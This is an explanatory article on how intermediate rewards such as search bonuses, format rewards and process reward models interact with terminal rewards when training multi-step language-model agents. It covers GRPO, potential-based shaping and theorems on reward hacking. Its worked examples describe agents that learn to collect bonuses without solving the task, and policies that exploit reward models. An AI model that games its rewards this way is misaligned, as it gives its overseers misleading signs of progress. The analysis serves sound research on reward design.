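# Consistency between intermediate and terminal rewards in the training of multi-step agents

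## Multi-step tasks and the rewards given along the way

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to take well-rewarded actions more often. Researchers long applied the method mainly to games and robot control. Since about 2022, developers have also used it on large language models, first to make their replies closer to what people prefer and later to train them to work through mathematics problems, debug code or search the web.

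In a multi-step task, it is often clear only at the end whether the agent has succeeded. Designers therefore tend to reward the agent for succeeding and, to help it get there, add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as a search that ran without error or a reasoning step that looks sound. But training pushes the agent toward whatever earns the most total reward, and a badly sized intermediate reward can make some other behaviour earn more than succeeding does. Reinforcement learning researchers have long asked when the two kinds of reward agree, and the question has returned with language-model agents, whose tasks can run to a hundred turns.

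### States, actions and return

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward. In chess the state is essentially the position on the board and the action is a move. Language-model agents are more complicated to describe. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among an agent's actions, treats the state as the conversation so far, any retrieved text and the condition of the environment, which the agent can observe only in part. The action is the agent's whole response in one turn, which contains many tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one after another. The result of an action is partly random, since a tool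 may fail or a web page may have changed.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, sampled from the current policy. The terminal reward is given at the end for how the task turned out, and is typically 1 if a checking program (a verifier) accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. An intermediate reward is any reward given before the end, for a step, a turn or a subgoal. Neither reward is quite the same as the final objective, which is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, since a verifier can, for example, accept a wrong answer.

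The return adds up all the rewards in a rollout:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. If γ = 1, the timing makes no difference. The sum includes all of the agent's rewards, so an algorithm that works from the total treats a return of 1 from ten small bonuses the same as a return of 1 from a correct answer.

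### How a reward changes the policy

Most methods for training language-model agents are policy-gradient methods. They sample some rollouts, work out for each action whether it did better or worse than expected, and shift the network's parameters to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the estimate:

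$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ actions in the sampled batch. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters θ to make action $a_n$ more probable in state $s_n$. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_n$, which measures how much better the action did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. The baseline matters because rewards have no natural zero. If every rollout earned between 5 and 6, an update without a baseline would raise the probability of every action the agent tried, including the poor ones, and the differences between actions would show only over many samples.

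In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues propose, the baseline is a learned value function, usually a second neural network, that predicts from each state the return still to come. The advantage is then roughly the return the agent actually received minus the predicted return. If the prediction was 0.4 and the attempt ended in a success worth 1, the action's advantage is +0.6; if the attempt failed, it is −0.4. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, changing it further no longer improves the training objective. This is called clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 stood for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with the 20% limit and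 −0.39 without a limit.

For language models the value function is a burden. It is typically about as large as the policy, and, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token before. That paper, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an alternative called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It drops the value function and samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, so that the other rollouts serve as the baseline. If rollout $i$ earned $r_i$, its advantage is

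$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. When the reward comes only from the result, every token in the rollout receives this same $A_i$. GRPO otherwise keeps PPO's clipping. (Zhang writes the formula without the division, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.)

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used GRPO to train DeepSeek's reasoning model, sampled 16 rollouts per group. If each rollout in such a group earns a reward of 1 or 0 and eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only two succeed, each success gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so a success affects the update more when it is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, notes that hard prompts can supply a strong signal for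 this reason. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal.

### Why a terminal reward alone teaches slowly

That last case is the usual one when a task is long and the agent is still bad at it. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained policy gets each of them right half the time. It completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so roughly 98% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no success. The agent may get seven steps right in one rollout and two in another, but the terminal reward is 0 for both. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the right-or-wrong reward as simple but so sparse that the training signal becomes very noisy.

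Even when an agent succeeds, the terminal reward does not show which of its actions caused the success. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. GRPO with a terminal reward reinforces every action in a successful rollout equally, including the useless ones, and penalises every action in a failed rollout equally. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. In one set-up that Zhang cites, where agents repaired real software, an attempt averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which concerns agents that work through a computer's command line, likewise notes that group statistics summarise whole rollouts and do not identify which step changed the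 outcome.

Zhang estimates that for a task of 100 turns with a success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse than in single-turn reasoning. This is a rough argument from the variance of the gradient, and I would not rely on the exact factor.

Training on the final reward alone is slow, but it can still work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, was trained on little more than whether its final answer was right. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It helped that the model could already solve about one problem in six, so many groups of 16 attempts included a success. It also helped that each rollout was one long response, with no tools or outside environment that could fail.

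An agent that uses tools can fare much worse. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer trivia questions, with at most one Wikipedia search before each answer. They compared three versions of GRPO:

- With outcome rewards only, the agent gradually stopped searching.
- With rewards for the search added into the same total, it searched reliably and matched the reference answer exactly 33% of the time.
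- With the same rewards, but a separate advantage for the search turn, it matched 50% of the time.

The gap between 33% and 50% is the most interesting because the rewards were identical and only the assignment of credit differed. The outcome-only result is harder to interpret because the paper's results table lists no exact matches for that agent, while the abstract puts the baselines at 20–30%. The task was also very short, with only two turns.

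### The usual intermediate rewards

The oldest kind of intermediate reward is the subgoal bonus, which an agent receives for reaching a point that usually lies on the way to the goal, such as picking up a key or capturing a piece in chess. Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the book, illustrates the risk with a chess program that is rewarded for captures and so may pursue them even if it loses the game.

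Tool-call and format rewards are common in language-model training because a simple program can check them. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for a search that ran without error and 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared in the search results. Their outcome rewards were 0.5 if the final response contained an accepted answer, another 1.0 for an exact match, and up to 0.4 for correctly placed tags. An agent that searched well and then answered wrongly could therefore still receive 0.7 plus its format rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between the right tags. A format reward often arrives with the terminal reward at the end of a rollout, but it depends on how the agent presents its work rather than on whether the result is right, so it can conflict with getting the right result just as an earlier reward can. For example,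 when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, the text became more readable but performance fell slightly.

For reasoning, developers can also use a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each step of a solution. They can get training data for a PRM without human graders by sampling several continuations from each step and labelling the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Zhang traces this approach to a method called Math-Shepherd. *DeepSeekMath* tried PRM scores inside GRPO. It normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the scores of the steps that followed, so tokens in the same rollout could receive different advantages. A PRM is a neural network and can be wrong, and *DeepSeek-R1* left such models out of its reasoning training because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit them.

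Intermediate rewards can also be negative. A small penalty on every step encourages the agent to finish sooner, and is the usual way to train a robot to get out of a maze quickly. Language-model training with PPO commonly includes a penalty at each token for diverging from a reference copy of the model. GRPO moves that penalty out of the reward and into the training objective.

Zhang regards PRMs as a form of credit assignment, a way to divide the terminal reward among the steps that earned it. That description fits only if the shares add up to the terminal reward. Dividing a fixed sum leaves each rollout's total unchanged, whereas adding a bonus changes the total and can change which rollout scores highest. GRPO can magnify even small bonuses. If all 16 rollouts in a group fail and eight of them collected a bonus of 0.1, dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages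 of +1 and −1, the same as if eight had solved the task. Bonuses therefore help an agent that has not yet succeeded, but the agent can also learn to collect them without solving the task.

### A search agent with ten turns

A small invented example makes the conflict easy to calculate. A search agent has ten turns to answer a question. In each turn it either searches or answers, and an answer ends the episode. A correct answer earns a terminal reward of 1, a wrong answer or no answer earns 0, and each search earns a bonus $b$. The discount factor is 1. Only three policies are up for comparison:

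| Policy | What it does | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | searches twice, then answers | 0.8 |
| B | searches ten times and never answers | 0 |
| C | searches nine times, then answers | 0.3 |

Policy C does worse than A because by the tenth turn its context (the text the model works from) has filled with irrelevant search results. Policy B is the degenerate case, in which the agent repeats the rewarded step for as long as it can and never does the task.

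When $b = 0$, only the terminal reward counts, and A is the best policy. A designer might still want $b$ above zero, because an agent that has not yet learned to search will seldom find the answer, and the bonus gives it something to learn from until then. When does adding $b$ leave A the best policy, and what happens in training when it does not?

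## What it means for rewards to agree

Whether the search bonus leaves policy A the best is a question about averages. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the terminal reward that a policy π earns on average over many rollouts, and $J_I(\pi)$ the intermediate reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted if there is a discount factor. Training tries to raise the sum

$$J(\pi) = J_T(\pi) + J_I(\pi),$$

but the designer still judges the agent by $J_T$. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement in the same way: the added reward speeds up learning, and the original objective remains the measure of success. Agreement is therefore a relation between $J_T$ and $J$, and there are at least four relations that the word could mean.

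### Four kinds of agreement

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Order agreement | Of any two policies, the one with the higher $J_T$ also has the higher $J$, and ties stay ties |
| Best-policy agreement | The policies with the highest $J$ are exactly those with the highest $J_T$ |
| Update agreement | At the current policy, a small step in the direction that raises $J$ fastest also raises $J_T$ |
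| Rollout agreement | Of any two single rollouts, the one with the higher terminal reward also has the higher total return |

Update agreement means $\nabla J_T \cdot \nabla J > 0$ at the current policy, so it can hold early in training and fail later. Rollout agreement is one way to formalize the hope that good steps go with good outcomes.

Order agreement implies best-policy agreement, since two identical rankings have the same policies at the top. It also implies update agreement wherever the gradient of $J_T$ is nonzero. Under order agreement, $J$ must equal a positive multiple of $J_T$ plus a constant, so their gradients point in the same direction. None of the other implications holds.

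The search agent shows that the best policy can stay the same while the order of the policies below it changes. With a bonus of $b = 0.05$, the totals are 0.9 for A, 0.75 for C and 0.5 for B, which is the same order as by terminal reward. Suppose we add a policy M that searches twice, then answers with probability 0.45 and otherwise keeps searching to the end without answering. M answers correctly in 36% of rollouts and C in 30%, so M ranks above C by terminal reward. But M collects 6.4 bonuses on average, for a total of 0.68, which puts it below C. A ranks first by both measures.

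Two rewards that agree on the best policy can still lead to updates in different directions. Suppose an agent chooses among three plans with average terminal rewards of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intermediate reward raises the third plan's total to 0.4. The first plan is still the best. But if the agent has rarely tried it and splits its attempts between the other two, the next update mostly moves probability from the second plan to the third, and the success rate falls.

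The reverse can happen when the bonus is large. Suppose $b = 0.2$ and an agent nearly always searches until the last turn, where it either answers (policy C, with a total of 2.1) or searches once more (policy B, with 2.0). The update and the terminal reward both favour answering. But policy A, which answers correctly 80% of the time, has a total of only 1.2. The success rate would climb toward 30% and stop there, and for most of that time the training curve would show no sign of a problem.

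Rollout agreement does not guarantee that the total reward ranks plans correctly. Suppose success earns a terminal reward of 1, and the intermediate rewards of a rollout are capped below 1 so that every success outscores every failure. One plan earns no bonus and succeeds half the time, while another always earns a bonus of 0.9 and succeeds 40% of the time. The first plan's average total is 0.5 and the second's is 1.3, so training on the total moves the policy toward the plan that succeeds less often. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that when outcomes depend on chance, knowing which of two rollouts is better is not enough to find the best policy, because averages also depend on how much better it is. Without chance, the problem partly goes away, because a deterministic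 policy always produces the same rollout from a given start, and the rollout with the highest total also has the highest terminal reward.

Adding intermediate rewards can also preserve the ranking of policies while changing the ranking of individual rollouts. Suppose each search runs on a fast or a slow server with equal probability, and the agent receives +2 for a fast search and −2 for a slow one. These rewards average zero whatever the agent does, so they don't change the ranking of policies. But a rollout with one slow search and a correct answer has a return of −1, while one with a fast search and a wrong answer has a return of +2. The added rewards make training noisier without changing its objective on average.

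### Why the added term cannot be judged alone

All four relations compare the total reward with the terminal reward. Checking only whether the intermediate reward favours good behaviour can therefore suggest agreement where there is none, or hide agreement that exists.

A penalty of 0.3 for every correct answer, used alone, ranks policies in exactly the wrong order, since an agent does best by never being right. When the penalty is added to a terminal reward of 1 for success, a success receives 0.7 and a failure receives 0, so the policies rank in the same order as under the terminal reward alone.

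A reward term can also favour no policy over another. If every rollout lasts exactly ten turns, a bonus of 0.1 per turn adds 1 to every return and does not change how policies rank. This depends on the task: in the search task, an answer ends the episode, so the same bonus would favour policies that delay answering.

The search bonus has the opposite problem. A grader who looked at each search separately might approve every one because the query is reasonable and runs without error. Ten approved searches can still earn more reward than a correct answer. Similarly, a process reward model that labels 95% of steps correctly may still give scores that are inconsistent with the terminal reward. Consistency also depends on how the scores add up over a rollout, how large they are relative to the terminal reward, and whether the agent can get more of them by taking more steps.

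If the intermediate reward by itself ranks all policies as the terminal reward does, their sum also ranks them that way, so the sum doesn't need to be checked separately. But this is a strict requirement for a reward on single steps, and the penalty on correct answers shows that it isn't necessary.

### When two rewards order all policies alike

There is an exact answer to which changes of reward preserve the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved it while studying how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, but the theorem applies to any two rewards in the same environment. The two rewards order all policies alike if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

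- Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where Φ, the potential, is a fixed score attached to each state.
- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number $c > 0$.
- Redistribution over next states changes what the agent receives for landing in one next state or another, but keeps the average for each state and action the same. The +2 and −2 for fast and slow servers are an example.

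*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a later treatment of the theorem, assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that the discount factor is below 1. Policies may be random, but they can depend only on the current state. The result holds for one environment at a time, because redistribution depends on the probabilities of the next states. If a tool's failure rate changes, a bonus that used to average out may no longer do so.

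Why these three changes and no others? The average return is linear in the reward. For each state and action, count how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted, and call this visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ already averages over next states, which is why redistribution has no effect. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a reward is a list of $|S||A|$ numbers. Changing the policy can move the visit counts in $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent directions, one fewer per state than there are actions, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The difference is $|S|$, so there are $|S|$ independent ways to change the reward that add the same amount to every policy's return. A potential has one free number per state, which accounts for all of them. Apart from such constants, two linear functions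 give the same order only if one is a positive multiple of the other, and this is the scaling.

If adding an intermediate reward is to preserve the order of the policies, the theorem allows that reward to contain only a potential-based part, a part that averages to zero over next states, and a multiple of the terminal reward. The multiple can be negative, as with the charge of 0.3, provided it does not cancel the terminal reward. Most bonuses that designers use, including a fixed bonus for each search, do not have this form.

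In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential-based shaping, as Skalse and Abate note. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero at terminal states, so the constant doesn't qualify in a task that ends. This is why the bonus of 0.1 per turn was harmless only while every rollout had the same length.

Keeping only the best policies leaves the designer much more freedom. Skalse and colleagues also characterise this case. One may assign any new value $\Psi(s)$ to each state, so long as the new reward satisfies

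$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were best under the old reward. The inferior actions can fall short by any amount, so their order among themselves is free. Is it worth insisting on the whole order, then? The paper suggests that it may be prudent, because a learning algorithm often fails to find the best policy. If training stops at a mediocre policy, as it usually will for a large network on a hard task, the designer would like improvements on the way there to have been real ones.

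### How rarely different rewards avoid conflict

A designer might hope for something in between: a total that differs from the terminal reward, perhaps by treating some policies as equal, but never reverses a pair. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how often this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In the present case that means a pair with

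$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. So a reward can omit some things harmlessly if their combined value is small enough.

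This works only if the robot's choices are deterministic. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time. Under the true reward, that is worth 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1. Under the reward that omits the kitchen, they are worth 0.5 and 0, so the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders even in the harmless case.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards can be unhackable only if they order all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) The result also holds for the set of near-optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain small regions in which every action probability can vary freely.

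Policy M shows how the reversals arise. Let $p$ be the probability that M answers after two searches, so that M changes from policy B into policy A as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. At $b = 0.05$, M's terminal reward exceeds C's once $p$ passes 0.375, but its total reward exceeds C's only once $p$ passes 0.625. Between these values, M is better than C by terminal reward and worse by total reward. Preventing such reversals requires the two crossing points to coincide for every such mixture, which is the same condition as order agreement.

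*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, reaches the same result through gradients. If the gradients of $J_T$ and $J$ differ in direction at some policy, then moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. Small steps forward and backward along that direction give two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout some region of policies, however small, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Update agreement as defined above requires only that the angle between the gradients be less than 90 degrees, so reversals can still occur right next to the current policy.

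Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has another that differs from it in a non-trivial way but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, namely that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line. But language-model agents choose their words at random during training, so this result is of limited use for them.

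Almost any bonus outside the three permitted changes reverses the order of some pair of policies, but the agent may never encounter those policies, and the reversal may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts policies that do well by the true reward and badly by the reward in use, although an agent learning to wash dishes, in their example, is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the lack of a formal definition that fits realistic cases as a basic obstacle to preventing reward hacking. I think the theorem is a reason to stop looking for a bonus that never reverses anything and to ask how large the reversals can be.

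### A condition on size

A simple bound answers part of that question. Let $V$ be the largest difference in $J_I$ between any two policies, that is, how much the intermediate total can vary. Take two policies whose terminal rewards differ by more than $V$, with π the better one. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \underbrace{J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi')}_{>\,V} + \underbrace{J_I(\pi) - J_I(\pi')}_{\ge\,-V} > 0.$$

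The intermediate rewards can therefore reverse only policies whose terminal rewards lie within $V$ of each other.

Let $G$ be the gap in $J_T$ between the best deterministic policy and the second-best. If $V < G$, the best policy also has a higher total reward than every other deterministic policy. No random policy can do better, because its average return is a weighted average of the returns of deterministic policies. (If several policies tie for the highest $J_T$, $G$ is the gap to the next lower value, and the bonus can only affect which of the tied policies has the highest total reward.) The gap must be measured between deterministic policies, because a random policy that almost always acts like the best one can have a $J_T$ arbitrarily close to the best.

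In the search example, the best and second-best policies answer correctly with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, so $G = 0.5$. The bonus total ranges from $2b$ for A to $10b$ for B, so $V = 8b$. The condition is then $8b < 0.5$, which holds for any $b$ below 0.0625. The exact threshold is slightly higher, because the condition allows for the second-best policy also collecting the most bonuses, and C collects slightly fewer than B. The condition guarantees only that the best policy stays first. Lower ranks can still change, as M and C did at $b = 0.05$.

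The gap $G$ is much less useful for a real language model, which has an enormous number of deterministic policies. Two of them may differ only in how they answer one rare question, so $G$ can be practically zero. The first inequality still implies that the best policy by total reward is at most $V$ worse in terminal reward than the best policy by terminal reward. But $V$ can grow with the length of the task. If an agent has 100 turns and can receive 0.01 on each, $V$ can reach 1, the full value of the terminal reward, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

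The bound can also be far too pessimistic because it ignores any connection between the two rewards. In the trivia experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the search rewards came to almost half of the reward for an exactly correct answer, so the bound would allow the agent to give up much of its accuracy to collect them. But most of the search reward was for finding the answer in the search results, which also makes a correct answer more likely.

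Keeping an intermediate reward small does not guarantee that it agrees with the terminal reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a tiny number and by minus that number gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but order policies in opposite ways. The effect of a bonus depends on its size relative to the differences in terminal reward. In GRPO, even keeping the bonus small in this relative sense does not control the update, because normalisation can magnify a bonus of any size when a whole group fails.

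The total intermediate reward should vary little between policies. Individual rewards can be any size if they cancel over the rollout. They cancel under potential-based shaping, which gives every policy the same intermediate total, so $V$ is zero.

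## Potential-based shaping, the case where agreement is guaranteed

In potential-based shaping, an agent earns a reward when its situation improves and pays one back when its situation gets worse. With $\Phi(s)$ again as the designer's score for state $s$, the reward added to each move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, even if the designer chose the scores badly. The theorem also explained some earlier failures of shaping. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that was rewarded for cycling toward a goal but not penalized for cycling away from it, and so learned to ride in circles. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar theorem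 to Porteus (1975).

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose a rollout passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The agent's actions cannot affect the first, $\Phi(s_0)$. If the process never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the process does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies keep their order.

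With γ below 1, an agent can earn shaping rewards by staying in the same state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting state has a potential of −10. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and waiting forever earns a discounted total of 10. An agent that leaves at once for a state with potential 0 earns the same 10 in one step, so waiting gives no advantage over leaving.

The same sum works from any later state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. With shaping, this becomes

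$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the differences between actions do not change. *Reward Shaping* points out that the exact advantages therefore do not change either. Since the identity holds for every policy, as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The proof holds even if the scores are poor, but better scores are more useful. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. With this potential, the best actions have an average shaped reward of zero, and any worse action immediately gets a negative reward equal, on average, to the return it loses. A designer who knew these values would have no need to train the agent, but a rough estimate may be available. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to cross a grid with a reward of -1 per step,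 and its moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential also depended on how many flags it already had.

### The search agent with a potential

In the search example, with γ = 1, suppose the designer sets the potential to 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after one search and 0.8 after two. The potential then falls in equal steps to 0.3 after nine searches, and it is 0 once the episode ends.

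Under policy A, the agent earns 0.3 for each of its two searches. Its answer ends the episode, which subtracts the potential of 0.8 and adds a terminal reward that averages 0.8, so its total is 0.6. Under policy C, the potential also rises to 0.8, but it falls by 0.5 over the next seven searches, and the total is 0.1. Under policy B, the agent never answers, and its total is −0.2. Each total is the policy's terminal reward minus 0.2, the potential of the starting state.

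The individual rewards are also more informative than a fixed search bonus. The agent loses about 0.07 in reward as soon as it makes the third search, whereas a fixed bonus would have rewarded that search like the first two.

Now suppose the designer makes two mistakes. One is to give the state after ten searches a potential of 0.9, on the theory that so much material must be nearly as good as an answer. The other is to reset the potential to zero only when the agent answers and not when it runs out of turns. Policy B then keeps 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and beats A:

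| Policy | Average terminal reward | Total with a correct reset | Total with both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The 0.9 matters only because there is no reset. A stays ahead only if the score after ten searches is below 0.8, so the outcome depends on how well the designer guessed.

### Potentials where an episode stops

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced this kind of failure to the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$. In his example, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

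The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the shaping reward for the last move subtracts whatever the agent has built up on the way. Grześ had earlier proposed setting that shaping reward itself to zero. This doesn't work, because the sum then stops one state earlier and the agent keeps the potential of the state from which it made its last move.

A final state here means any state in which a rollout stops, including the one the agent is in when it reaches a step limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that continue past it. For a language-model agent, the designer would have to set the potential to zero whether the rollout ends with an answer, a turn limit, a full context window or a crashed tool. If a network learns the potential, training does not ensure that it is zero at the end, so the designer has to impose that condition, as Bahrpeyma stresses.

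Giving every final state a potential of zero is safe whether γ = 1 or γ < 1. A shared nonzero potential $c$ also works when γ = 1, because every rollout gains the same constant. When γ < 1, it contributes $\gamma^N c$, which depends on the length of the rollout, so an agent could gain by finishing sooner or later.

### What the necessity claim covers

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a reward without the potential-based form may change the best policy unless the designer can assume something more about the task. No other form is therefore safe in every environment. People sometimes take this to mean that every other bonus is harmful, which the result does not show.

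With a search bonus of $b = 0.05$, A stays in first place with a total of 0.9. If the agent later moves to a better search engine and C's nine searches lead to a correct answer half the time, C's total becomes 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. C then overtakes A, although A is still right 80% of the time. The potential-based reward would have kept A ahead in both environments, with no change to the scores. The claim therefore matters most to a designer who doesn't know how the environment behaves. In a single known environment, scaling and redistribution over next states also preserve the order of the policies, as the previous section explained.

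*Reward Shaping* calls the result a partial converse because the proof assumes that the transition dynamics are, in a technical sense, complete. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened it by treating the states as points on a graph and the shaping reward as a gradient along its edges. Someone who walks in a loop on a hill climbs exactly as far as they descend. Similarly, when γ = 1, the shaping rewards sum to zero for an agent that returns to the same state.

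The original theorem covers finite sets of states and actions. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies to more general state spaces and unbounded costs, provided the potential meets further conditions.

### Potentials that depend on the action or the time

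A designer may want to score an action rather than a state, for instance because searching is usually a good first move. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan allowed for this in 2003 with a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ and the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, where $a'$ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains now depends on the agent's choice:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

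An agent that picks the action with the highest $Q'$ would be biased against actions that the designer scored highly, so it has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before choosing. This is easy for a program that keeps a table of action values. A language model trained with policy gradients has no such table and samples actions directly from its policy, so the correction does not carry over directly.

Potentials can also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

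$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the potential in force when the agent is in $s$ and $\Phi_{t+1}$ the one in force when it arrives in $s'$. The agent has to pay back on leaving a state exactly the score that it received on arriving. If a state's potential is 0.5 on arrival and a revision lowers it to 0.3 before the agent leaves, an agent that pays back only 0.3 keeps 0.2. As in the fixed case, the potentials must be bounded and the final one must be zero. Such a potential can even be the agent's own current estimate of its future return, an approach by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) that Bahrpeyma reviews.

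Some algorithms store old steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling the stored shaping rewards. If the program updates the arrival score but not the departure score, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the terms cancel, but the training target changes every time the potential is revised. The theorem doesn't cover how well a network learns from a changing target.

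### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

It is often easier to say "reward this action" than to find a suitable potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that seemed to make any advice safe. The agent learns a second value function Φ from the advice with its sign reversed, alongside its ordinary one. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

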